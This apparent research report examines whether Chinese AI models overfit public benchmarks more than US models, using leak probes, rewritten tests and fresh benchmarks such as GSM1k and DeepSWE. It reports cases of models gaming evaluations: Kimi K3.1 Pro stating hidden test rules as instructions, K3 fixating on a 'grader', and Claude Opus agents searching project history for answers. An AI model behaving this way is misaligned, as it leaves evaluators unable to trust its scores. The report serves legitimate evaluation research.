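# Do Chinese AI Models Overfit Public Benchmarks More Than US Models? Evidence from Fresh and Private Tests

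## How overfitting could hide part of the gap between Chinese and US models

Chinese developers such as DeepSeek publish AI models that score close to the best US models on public benchmarks, which are tests whose questions, and usually answers, anyone can read. Researchers and governments use these scores to estimate a lag, the number of months it takes a Chinese model to reach a level of capability after a US model has. But developers can prepare a model for a public test, and the model may then overfit, meaning that it scores higher on that test than on new problems of the same kind and difficulty. If Chinese models overfit public benchmarks more than US models do, lags computed from those benchmarks are too short.

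The measured gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, and US models depends on the choice of tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tests AI models for the US government, compared them on two sets of benchmarks. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen and reported, V4 Pro was about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. On CAISI's own suite, part of which is unpublished, it performed like GPT-5, which was then eight months old. The two-month figure is CAISI's interpretation of DeepSeek's scores. DeepSeek's own technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), however, put the model's reasoning "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the best models of the day. Overfitting could explain the difference between two months and eight, but so could the fact that the two sets of benchmarks test partly different skills.

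### From a score to a lag

One way to compute a lag is to measure how long Chinese or open-weight models take to reach a score that a US or closed model has already reached. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, so the lag is about 4.3 months at each threshold where these were the first closed and first open-weight models to cross. CAISI instead fits a single capability number to each model's results across many benchmarks and draws a trend line through the best models of each country. The lag in months is then the gap in scores divided by the frontier's monthly gain.

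The lag is the time between a US model reaching 70% and a Chinese model doing the same. Overfitting makes it look too short if it helps the Chinese model reach 70% early, and too long if it helps the US model do so. The LessWrong post gives two possible examples of US models benefiting. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a mostly unpublished mathematics test, and closed models may have had some exposure to the ARC-AGI reasoning tests through their developers' services. If both sides gain about equally, the errors roughly cancel, so the lag can be accurate even when overfitting is widespread. It is too short only if Chinese models overfit more.

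### How leakage and tuning raise scores

Test leakage occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers enter the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), by a team from the Chinese research laboratory GAIR and Xinxu AI, calls this "benchleaking". The paper distinguishes it from "benchmaxxing", in which a developer works to raise a model's score on a benchmark without training on its test questions. A more descriptive name for benchmaxxing is benchmark-targeted tuning.

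Leakage raises a model's score when the model recalls an answer it would otherwise have got wrong, so the same leak helps a weaker model more. If a fifth of a test has leaked and two models recall every leaked answer, the one that would otherwise score 60% gains 8 points, while the one that would otherwise score 90% gains 2. The Chinese model is usually the weaker one in a comparison, so greater overfitting would not show that its developer had been more careless with test data.

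Evidence from an older arithmetic test fits this. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote 1,205 new problems to match GSM8K, a public set of school word problems. The strongest models did almost as well on the new problems as on GSM8K. Mistral Large was the only model from the French company Mistral whose score did not drop, and the researchers doubted that Mistral had taken special care with the data for that model alone. They thought it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test.

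Zhang and colleagues also found that leakage explains only part of overfitting. A model that has trained on a text tends to assign it a high probability, so they compared the probability each model gave to the GSM8K test with the size of its drop in score. The rank correlation was 0.36. One of the most overfitted models gave the test a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, gave it a high probability but showed minimal overfitting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers collect training data that resembles a benchmark, or choose which version of a model to release by its benchmark scores. Both are forms of tuning that don't require leaked questions.

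Tuning is harder to judge than leakage because much of it is ordinary engineering. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, accept it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, and measure how far it distorts comparisons. They compared 56 base models, which have had general training but no training to follow instructions, from before and after November 2023. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models led the older ones by 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 points on GSM8K. When the researchers trained all 56 on the same task-related data, the lead shrank to about half a point on each test. Some model families also looked clearly superior to others until every model had received the same tuning.

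Tuning teaches models some real skills. The newer models had no lead on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, but a similar lead appeared when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recast the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. The newer models had apparently become better at multiple-choice questions in general. That gain would carry over to a fresh multiple-choice test, so it is not overfitting in the sense used here, and comparing old and new questions would not reveal it. It can still mislead people who treat the score as a measure of broad ability. In *Benchmark Shadows*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the training data while keeping the training settings fixed, and found that benchmark-aligned data raised narrow scores but limited broader development.

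Fresh tests can expose other gains, which are so narrow that they shrink or vanish when the material changes. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) describes high-scoring speech-recognition models that output a benchmark's reference transcript even where the audio contradicts it. This behavior often weakened with new speakers from the same domain.

### The differential drop

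A fresh test is one that its makers wrote or published after the collection of the model's training data. Let P be a model's score on a public benchmark and F its score on a fresh test, with C for the Chinese model and U for the US model. The differential drop is

D = (P_C − F_C) − (P_U − F_U).

A positive D means the Chinese model's score fell more than the US model's from the public test to the fresh one. A private test, whose questions the evaluator does not publish, can replace the fresh test.

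The following numbers are invented. The frontier is assumed to gain 2.5 points a month on both tests.

| | Public test | Fresh test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| US model | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Chinese model | 78 | 60 | 18 |
| US lead | 2 | 10 | D = 8 |
| Lag | 0.8 months | 4 months | |

The extra 3.2 months are D divided by the monthly gain, 8 / 2.5. The US model's 10-point loss does not by itself increase the lag, because if both models had lost 10 points, the lag would have stayed at 0.8 months. The assumed monthly gain at the frontier matters more. If the frontier gained 5 points a month on the fresh test instead of 2.5, the fresh lag would be 2 months rather than 4, with the same D.

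D is also noisy because it combines the errors of four scores. If those errors are independent and each test has 100 questions, D in the example has a standard error of about 9 points, which is larger than D itself. With 1,000 questions per test, the standard error is about 3 points. The evaluator's set-up can shift scores as much as chance does. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the research group Epoch AI measured 55% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with a reported 65%. Epoch AI attributes the difference to evaluation settings. A model's public and fresh scores should therefore come from the same harness, meaning the software, tools, instructions and token limits the evaluator uses to run the model.

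Percentage points become misleading near the top of the scale, where models make few errors. The usual remedy is to convert each score p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), before subtracting. Suppose a US model falls from 98% to 95% and a Chinese model from 90% to 85%. The Chinese model loses more points, 5 against 3. But the US model's odds of success fall by a factor of 2.6, from 49:1 to 19:1, while the Chinese model's fall by a factor of 1.6, from 9:1 to 5.7:1. D is therefore negative in log-odds. The scores in the table are far enough below 100% that both scales give D the same sign. The odds there fall by a factor of 1.7 for the US model and 2.4 for the Chinese one.

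There is a theoretical reason to prefer log-odds. In the statistical model that CAISI uses, which comes from the scoring of school exams, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty. If every question on a fresh test is harder by the same amount, every AI model loses the same amount in log-odds on each question, and the subtraction in D removes it. This is only approximately true for a whole test that mixes easy and hard questions. Image classification offers some empirical support. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021), a straight line through old and new scores on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, explained 99.8% of the variation when scores were in log-odds and 98.1% when they were raw accuracies.

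### Which US model to compare with

D depends on which US model is used for comparison. Measuring the distance to the frontier requires the best US model at the time. A US model with the same public score is better for testing whether a Chinese model is unusually overfitted. P_C and P_U are then equal, so D reduces to F_U − F_C, the US model's lead on the fresh test.

The reason for matching Chinese and US models by public score comes from image classification. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) plotted the accuracy of 78 standard models on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled pictures, against their accuracy on a newly collected version. Every model did worse on the new pictures, and the old score predicted the new one almost perfectly. Because a drop was normal, they looked at how far each model's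 new score was from the score that the trend predicted, which they call effective robustness. When a Chinese and a US model have the same public score, the US model's score on a new test serves as a rough version of that prediction.

Comparison with the frontier lacks this safeguard. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) gives the trend as a line in log-odds, with a slope w and an intercept b:

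log-odds of expected new score = w × log-odds of old score + b.

If w is 1, all models on the line lose the same amount. If w is greater than 1, weaker models lose more than stronger ones even if they overfit equally, so comparing a Chinese model with a stronger US model gives a positive D.

The invented example could also include a smaller US model that scores 78 on the public test and 60 on the fresh one. The Chinese model is still 4 months behind the frontier on the fresh test, so its public score still understates the lag. But D against the smaller US model is zero, so there is no sign that the overfitting is specific to Chinese models. Whatever lowers the fresh-test scores of models at that level has affected both.

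Comparison with a matched US model can also mislead, because that model may have reached 78 partly through overfitting. A D of zero would then mean only that the two models' scores are equally inflated. Using several matched models is safer than using one, and Zhang and colleagues grouped models by their GSM8K scores for this purpose.

### What each kind of test can detect

Evaluators can look for overfitting in five main ways. Some can reveal leakage itself, while others can only show a drop in performance that leakage or tuning might explain.

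| Check | What the evaluator does | What it can detect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for leaked questions | Prompts a model and looks for other test questions in its output | Leakage | Tuning; leaked material that the prompts fail to bring out |
| Rewritten test | Changes the details or requirements of known problems | Reliance on the original problems | Tuning that also helps with the rewritten version; changes in difficulty |
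| Newly written test | Writes new problems in the style of an old benchmark | Gains from leakage or tuning that do not carry over | Whether the difficulty really matches |
| Recent contest | Uses problems that appeared after training | The same, for contest problems | Changes in difficulty between years; small numbers of problems |
| Private test | Keeps the questions unpublished | Gains that depend on access to public questions | Whether it measures the same skill as the public test |

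A leak search can produce the most direct evidence, because a model that writes out a complete test question absent from its input was very probably trained on it. Finding no matches is weaker evidence, and the GAIR team caution that it does not establish that the training data were clean. Their method also needs a base model, which developers of closed models do not release, so it cannot test most leading US models.

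The other four checks can yield a D, but a D alone cannot distinguish leakage from tuning. A D is more reliable the more closely the two tests match. Zhang and colleagues gave people 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could. The participants solved an average of 4.07 problems from the old test and 4.36 from the new one, so the models' scores are unlikely to have dropped because the new test was harder. Private tests rarely come with such a check. Some are also only semi-private, because the evaluator has sent the questions through companies' model services, where the companies may have seen them.

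Whether a test is fresh depends on the model being tested. Epoch AI lists DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks, as a benchmark written from scratch to limit leakage. By October 2026, DeepSWE had become the familiar test. Gavin Lo and Justin Lo altered 89 of its tasks to make a new benchmark, MaxxBench, and the GAIR team later ran two Chinese models on both versions to measure how far their scores fell on the altered tasks.

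## Searching models for leaked test questions

The most direct way to detect leakage is to look for test questions in what a model writes.

An older form of this check gives a model the beginning of a test question and lets it write the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used it to test Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for more than half of them. Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from the US company Meta, did so for about 4%. The Qwen model completed none of the problems published after Qwen2.5's release, so its MATH-500 result was not due to skill at guessing how such problems end.

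This comparison between a Chinese and a US model is narrow. It covers one benchmark, and Qwen2.5-Math had specialized training in mathematics, while Llama 3.1 is a general model. A developer in any country is more likely to pick up copies of a mathematics test if it collects a lot of mathematical text.

### Letting a model write past its answer

A model's ability to complete a half-finished test question is imperfect evidence that it saw the question in training, because the first half narrows down what the second half can be. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, published in November 2026, avoids this problem by searching for leaked questions without showing the model any part of them.

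Evaluators usually test a base model by giving it a few solved examples, typically five, followed by one test question. A base model continues text, so after answering it tends to write another question in the same format, and evaluators normally cut it off there. The GAIR team switched off the stopping rules and let each model write until it reached a fixed limit, which was at least 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) on most benchmarks. They then compared everything the model had written with the test set, excluding the question they had asked and the solved examples.

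In one example, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, was given a question from OpenBookQA, a set of 500 elementary science questions. The question was about how someone could save money for a vacation. The model picked "quit eating lunch out" and then wrote questions about where fog forms, what predators eat and an oak tree growing beside a sidewalk. All three are in the OpenBookQA test set, in that order, with the same options and correct answers. Of the 15 questions the model wrote after its answer, 14 matched the test set completely.

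Copied mistakes are even stronger evidence that a test question was in a model's training data. One of the 164 short programming problems in HumanEval has the misspelling "examble" in its description. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base and MiMo-V2.5-Base, a model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, reproduced that problem with the misspelling intact.

The GAIR team counted a leak only when a model reproduced the complete question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer together. Differences in capitalization and spacing don't matter, but a paraphrase doesn't count. For a programming problem, the model must reproduce the benchmark's own solution, not just write a different program that works. The rule is looser for GSM8K, where only the question and the final number have to match, not the worked solution.

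### Leakage in four Chinese base models

The GAIR team ran the probe on 20 benchmarks with four base models of similar size. Besides ERNIE and MiMo, they tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and Hy3-preview-Base, from the Chinese company Tencent. Baidu had compared ERNIE with the same three rivals at launch. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026) that ERNIE was the best model of its size in that comparison.

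The table gives the share of each test set that leaked under the strict rule, for seven of the 20 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate-level science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
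| MMLU (general knowledge) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous sentences) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |

ERNIE's leakage extends across programming, science and arithmetic, while MiMo's is almost entirely in HumanEval. Most of these benchmarks are old, and few people now use them to compare the best models. GPQA matters more because evaluators still test leading models on GPQA Diamond, a subset of its questions. ERNIE leaked more than a third of GPQA-Main. None of the other three models reproduced a GPQA-Main question with its options and answer, although MiMo reproduced only the question text for about 1% of the set.

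All four models are Chinese, so these results measure only the Chinese side of the differential drop and cannot show whether leakage is greater in Chinese models than in US ones. The probe would work just as well on a US base model with published weights, such as Llama 3.1. The results do show large differences among Chinese developers. For this kind of leakage, an adjustment to the lag based on ERNIE's results would be far too large for DeepSeek.

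The probe also doesn't show how the questions got into the training data. ERNIE wrote out test questions in their original order, which suggests that its training data included copies of whole test files. A developer could have added these files deliberately or failed to filter them out of a large collection of web pages and code. The files must have entered during general training, because Baidu's *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) describes the published weights as a snapshot from the end of that stage, after 33.5 trillion tokens of text.

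Baidu also offers the model as "a clean research baseline", meaning that it has had no later training that could interfere with an experiment. Leaked tests make it less useful for this purpose, because a researcher who trains ERNIE further and sees its GSM8K score rise could not easily tell whether the new training had improved its arithmetic or its recall of the answers.

### Marking every leaked question wrong

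The GAIR team calculated an "Anti-Hack score" to estimate how much the leaks had raised each model's score. They took the model's results from an ordinary test run, marked every leaked question wrong, and divided the remaining correct answers by the total number of questions. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and 30 of those 90 have leaked, its Anti-Hack score is 60%.

ERNIE had the highest average of the four models before this adjustment and the lowest after it.

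| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on 20 benchmarks | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Anti-Hack average | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |
| Points lost | 1.5 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 16.6 |
| Points lost, ignoring WinoGrande matches | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 16.0 |
| Points lost if matching the question is enough | 3.5 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 24.2 |

The fourth row leaves out WinoGrande because its matches are false positives. WinoGrande consists of pairs of sentences that differ by one word and have opposite answers. In "Sarah was a much better surgeon than Maria so _ always got the easier cases", the blank stands for Maria, but changing "easier" to "harder" makes the answer Sarah. A model given one sentence can write the other without having seen it before. All four models matched between 12.6% and 14.4% of the set, including the two with few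 matches elsewhere. These false matches account for about a third of the points that DeepSeek and Hy3 lost.

DROP, a reading test, may produce some false matches in a similar way. It asks several questions about the same passage, so a model given the passage only has to generate another of those questions to produce a match. The four models again had similar rates, from 1.9% to 3.3%.

HumanEval accounts for 3.7 of the 5 points that MiMo lost. Without HumanEval and WinoGrande, MiMo's average would fall by 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 for both DeepSeek and Hy3. MiMo's poor result is therefore weak evidence about its scores outside programming.

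The Anti-Hack score over-corrects because it assumes that a model would have failed every leaked question. It cuts ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91% to 17%, while DeepSeek's model, with almost no detected leakage on that test, scores 84%. A model of ERNIE's size would surely solve most school arithmetic problems without having seen them.

A milder correction is to score a model only on the questions it did not reproduce. The published percentages are enough to estimate this score for ERNIE.

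| Benchmark | ERNIE's score on leaked questions | ERNIE's score on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 99% | 97% |
| GSM8K | 92% | 86% |
| GPQA-Main | 76% | 50% |

On the two easy tests, ERNIE did nearly as well on the questions it had not reproduced, so memorizing the others added little to its scores. On GPQA-Main, it scored 26 points lower on the questions it had not reproduced. Its reported score on the whole of GPQA-Main is 59%, while the other three models score between 48% and 51%, about the same as ERNIE on the questions it did not reproduce. Leakage could therefore explain its entire lead there.

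The milder correction, applied to all 20 benchmarks, lowers ERNIE's average by only about 1 point, to roughly 84, and ERNIE stays in first place. This correction is probably too mild, because ERNIE may also have trained on questions that the probe failed to detect. On HumanEval, it reproduced 158 of the 164 problems and solved the other six. A training set that contained the 158 very likely contained those six as well. The leaked questions may also have been easier or harder than the rest. The data are therefore consistent with a drop of about 1 to 16.6 points, and whether ERNIE loses first place depends on which correction one uses.

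### Why finding no match does not show clean data

The strict rule misses some leaks. HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval but tests the programs more thoroughly, and its reference solutions can differ. ERNIE reproduced 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions, but it reproduced both the question and the dataset's own solution in only 6.1% of cases. The Anti-Hack score therefore takes only 6 points off its HumanEval+ result, compared with 96 points off its HumanEval result.

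The last row of the table of averages counts reproducing the question alone as a leak. All four models lose more points under this looser rule, but the two groups remain, with DeepSeek and Hy3 well below MiMo and ERNIE. The rule also counts more coincidences as leaks, since some benchmarks have questions short enough that a model could write them by chance.

The probe also depends on how the test appeared in a model's training data. A model trained on a whole test file learns that one question follows another. If the same questions were instead scattered across forums and textbooks, answering one would not make the model particularly likely to write the next. MATH-500 may be an example. None of the four models produced a complete match, but the 2025 method, which supplies the opening of each question, could still find memorized problems that the continuation probe would miss.

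Later training can also expose a clean base model to test material, and most estimates of the lag compare finished models. The low figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base predate that training, so they do not show whether the finished V4 models are clean.

### Hidden test rules in Kimi K3.1 Pro

In *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules* (November 2026), a report for R40 Research, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker present evidence of leakage in a finished model. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in October 2026. They used Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out tasks on a computer by typing commands. A set of tests that the agent cannot see while it works then checks the result.

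According to the summary in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, in 23.3% of its attempts K3.1 Pro stated rules that exist only in the hidden tests as if they were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. Schaeffer and Räuker also edited task files to contradict a hidden rule, and K3.1 Pro kept following the hidden rule. This result is the most telling in the study because a capable model might guess a sensible requirement that nobody had given it, but it should drop the guess when the task contradicts it.

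The GAIR team repeated the main measurement on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task. A second AI model judged whether the agent had stated a hidden rule that appeared neither in its instructions nor in anything it had read during the task. Excluding rules the agent had read during the task separates recall from looking up answers during a test, which US agents have also done. K3.1 Pro stated such a rule on 9 of 63 tasks, or 14.3%, and K3 on 1 of 63. If the two models were equally prone to this, a split this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The rate for K3.1 Pro is lower than in the R40 study, but with only 63 tasks the difference could be chance.

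In a second experiment, the GAIR team wrote the opening of each model's reasoning so that the model would continue by listing its instructions. K3.1 Pro then listed hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, and K3 did so on 6 of 66. This prompt probably produces guesses as well as recalled rules, which would explain why K3's rate also rose. The judge's findings are only possible cases of recall, and some are more convincing than others.

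One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale. K3.1 Pro listed the exact ranges that the hidden test allows for all four voices and presented them as instructions, though the task mentions no ranges. Musical knowledge might account for the numbers, since harmony textbooks give conventional ranges for each voice, but not for presenting them as instructions. Another case is harder to explain by subject knowledge. While calculating the radioactivity of a food sample, K3.1 Pro considered an extra correction that it judged physically justified. It rejected the correction on the grounds that its instructions ruled it out, though they did not, and its answer fell within the range that the hidden test accepts.

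If K3.1 Pro did memorize these rules, it most likely did so in its later training. The launch post on the Kimi website describes it as Kimi K3 with much more of that training across "hundreds of downstream domains", including reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. The two models therefore share the same general training, but only the newer one often states hidden rules. It could have learned them even if the text of the tests was not in its training data, because a model that practices on the benchmark's own tasks, or on close copies, could learn the rules from which attempts earn a reward. The tasks may well have been available, because the Terminal-Bench developers describe version 4.0 as an update that repairs existing tasks, adjusts their time and memory limits and removes those that had become too easy.

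Kimi K3 had already shown a milder sign of tuning. The biology software company LatchBio ran the model on its own benchmarks and read many of the 2,544 records of K3's attempts. *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that K3 constantly referred to a "grader", even where none existed, and spent much of its reasoning working out what the author of the test wanted. LatchBio had not noticed this habit in any other model. The habit suggests that K3 spent much of its training on graded tasks, but it is not evidence that LatchBio's questions had leaked.

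The Terminal-Bench findings affect the comparison with US models. Kimi's launch post reports a score of 65.7% for K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. If K3.1 Pro passed all nine suspect tasks only because it recalled rules, its score without those passes would be about 14 points lower, below GPT-6 Astra's. This is a worst case, and the Anti-Hack score is too harsh because it makes the same assumption. K3.1 Pro may have failed some of those tasks despite recalling the rule, or might have passed them without it. The replication also has no figures for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, and their scores would need the same check before anyone could say how much of the gap between the models the leak had hidden.

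## Rewritten and newly written test problems

A search for leaked questions can show that a model trained on a test, but it gives only a rough idea of how much that training raised the model's score. Evaluators can measure the effect by altering the problems in a known test, or writing new ones to match it, and seeing how far the score falls.

A small change to a problem should leave its difficulty about the same. The simplest change is to swap the numbers in a word problem. Some researchers automate this by turning each problem into a small program that generates a new version each time it runs. Zhang and colleagues point out that such versions cover only a tiny part of the possible problems, so a model that has learned the solution to the original may do well on all of them. New problems avoid this weakness, but the evaluator has to show that they are no harder than the old ones.

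### GSM1k, a replica of a school arithmetic test

GSM1k is a test that Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2024 to match GSM8K. The writers looked at three GSM8K problems whose solutions took the same number of steps, which served as an estimate of difficulty, and wrote a new problem with that many steps. They used no language models. A second person then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of 2,108 drafts, 1,375 passed this and the other quality checks. The team removed another 170 because the new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than the old ones, and language models struggle more with large numbers.

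To check how well the two tests matched, the researchers timed people on both. They showed 19 people sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k. The participants picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. The researchers also ran GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which could not have trained on GSM8K, and found little difference between their scores on the two tests. This check is useful because it measures difficulty for models rather than for people, but both models are weak and solve few such problems, so it could have missed a modest difference.

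The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 percentage points. For a model scoring 80%, the standard error of the difference between two tests of this size is about 1.6 points, so chance does not explain drops that large. Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models overfitted in almost every version and size. The Chinese company 01.AI's Yi models showed the same pattern to a lesser extent, as did Google's Gemma and Meta's CodeLlama. Scores for the GPT, Gemini and Claude models dropped little or not at all, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems.

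The most overfitted families were therefore American and French, and Yi was in the same milder group as two American families. In 2024, overfitting on this test depended more on how strong a model was than on where it came from.

Overfitted models could still solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on GSM1k than on the public test, but it solved more than half of the GSM1k problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times its size. A drop shows that the public score was too high, but the model may still be good for its size.

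### DeepSWE at its launch

School arithmetic has become too easy to separate the leading models, and many comparisons now use programming tasks. Many older programming tests come from the public history of software projects. VentureBeat explains that their makers take a bug fix or new feature, return the code to its earlier state and ask an AI agent to make the change again. The project's own tests then check the result. The original solution is online, so any AI developer's training data may include it.

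Datacurve, a company that produces training data for programming models, released DeepSWE in May 2026 to avoid this problem. The task writers created problems for 91 software projects but did not add the solutions to those projects. Datacurve engineer James Shi says in his talk *DeepSWE* (2026) that many of these writers maintain the projects they wrote tasks for. DeepSWE was a fresh test for every model available at its launch.

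Datacurve ran every model with the same harness, mini-SWE-agent. The table shows 12 of the 16 models on the first version's leaderboard.

| Model | Developer | DeepSWE score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI (US) | 70% ± 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI (US) | 56% ± 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic (US) | 54% ± 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic (US) | 28% ± 4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Google (US) | 28% ± 4 |
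| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot (China) | 24% ± 2 |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax (China) | 20% ± 4 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Xiaomi (China) | 19% ± 2 |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai (China) | 18% ± 1 |
| Grok Build 0.1 | xAI (US) | 13% ± 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google (US) | 10% ± 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | 8% ± 3 |

The leading models had scored much closer together on older public tests, in what Datacurve describes as a narrow band where neighboring results often overlap. DeepSeek V4 Pro had roughly matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek, not all of which test programming. If their public scores are treated as equal, V4 Pro's differential drop D is 20 points against Opus 4.6 and 48 against GPT-5.4.

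Other models' results do not divide neatly by country. Again assuming equal public scores, D for Kimi K2.6 against Opus 4.6 is only 4 points, within the margins of error. Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as badly as V4 Pro and scored below four of the five Chinese models on the leaderboard. These values of D are rough because a proper calculation requires public coding scores for every model from a single harness.

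The margins in the table also understate the uncertainty. Epoch AI describes them as run-to-run confidence intervals, based on four runs of each model through the whole set. They show how much a score would vary if Datacurve repeated the test with the same 113 tasks. A different set of 113 tasks could shift the scores further, adding a standard error of up to about 4 points for a model at 28%.

### Why a harder test widens gaps

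DeepSWE is harder than the older tests as well as newer. *SWE-Touch* (2026) reports that the reference solutions change an average of 730 lines of code in DeepSWE, 361 in SWE-Bench Pro and 13 in SWE-bench Verified. Datacurve reports a larger gap, with DeepSWE solutions needing 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-Bench Pro. DeepSWE's instructions are also about half as long as SWE-Bench Pro's, so an agent has to work out more of the steps.

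Longer tasks can widen the gap between models even when none of them has overfitted. In a hypothetical example, a US model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and a Chinese model 98% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task. On 10-step tasks they score 90.4% and 81.7%. On 100-step tasks they score 36.6% and 13.3%. The gap grows from 8.7 points to 23.3, and it also grows in log-odds. D is therefore positive even though neither model has seen the tasks before.

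DeepSeek V4 Pro's low score is therefore good evidence that it was weak at long programming tasks, but poor evidence that it had overfitted the shorter ones. The low score seems reliable. *RealSWE* (2026) identified 19 DeepSWE tasks as suitable candidates for its own benchmark, and a preview version of V4 Pro solved none of them. If its true success rate were 8% and it had one attempt at each task, it would fail all 19 about a fifth of the time.

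A closer match would need new tasks of the same length and type as the old ones, as in GSM1k. Without such tasks, an evaluator could compare V4 Pro with matched US models that are also about as good at long tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro may be such a model, and it scored almost the same as V4 Pro.

### Faulty graders

A programming benchmark also depends on its tests, which can reject correct solutions or accept wrong ones. *SWE-Bench ProMax* cites an audit that found flawed tests in nearly 60% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models had not solved. Some tests rejected correct solutions, and others checked requirements missing from the task description. *SWE-ABS* reports that one in five of the solutions that passed on a popular leaderboard was wrong, and that the tests were too weak to catch the errors.

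Tests that reject correct solutions can create a positive D even without overfitting. If a fifth of the tasks in an old benchmark are impossible to pass without having memorized the answers, models that haven't memorized them can score at most 80%, so a weaker Chinese model can come close to a stronger US one. A new benchmark with sound tests removes that limit, and the gap widens.

Weaknesses in the old tests have also raised US scores. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* described test leakage as a growing problem for that benchmark, with examples from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but agents working on its public tasks could sometimes find the answer in the project's stored history. Shi reports that Opus 4.6 looked for the answer there in 25% of the trials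 his team examined and Opus 4.7 in 18%, while Gemini models did so in about 1% and GPT models never did. These figures include searches that failed, and Shi doesn't give the number of trials.

If such lookups raised Opus 4.6's public score, a Chinese model with the same public score may have been better at solving the tasks. Opus 4.6 would then be too weak a model for the comparison, and D against it would be too small.

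DeepSWE also needed repairs. Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (June 2026) removed unreliable tests, fixed problems caused by changes in outside software, and moved grading to a separate, clean environment. Gemini 3.5 Flash's score rose from 28% to 37%, while GPT-5.5's score at its highest setting fell from 70% to 67%. Most other scores changed by less than 4 points, and the ranking of the top models stayed the same.

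All ten model configurations that Datacurve compared on both versions came from US companies, so the comparison doesn't show whether the repairs would have raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 8%. A rise as large as Gemini 3.5 Flash's would have doubled that score but still left it far behind GPT-5.4's. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 12% on the repaired version, so faults in the first version don't explain its poor result.

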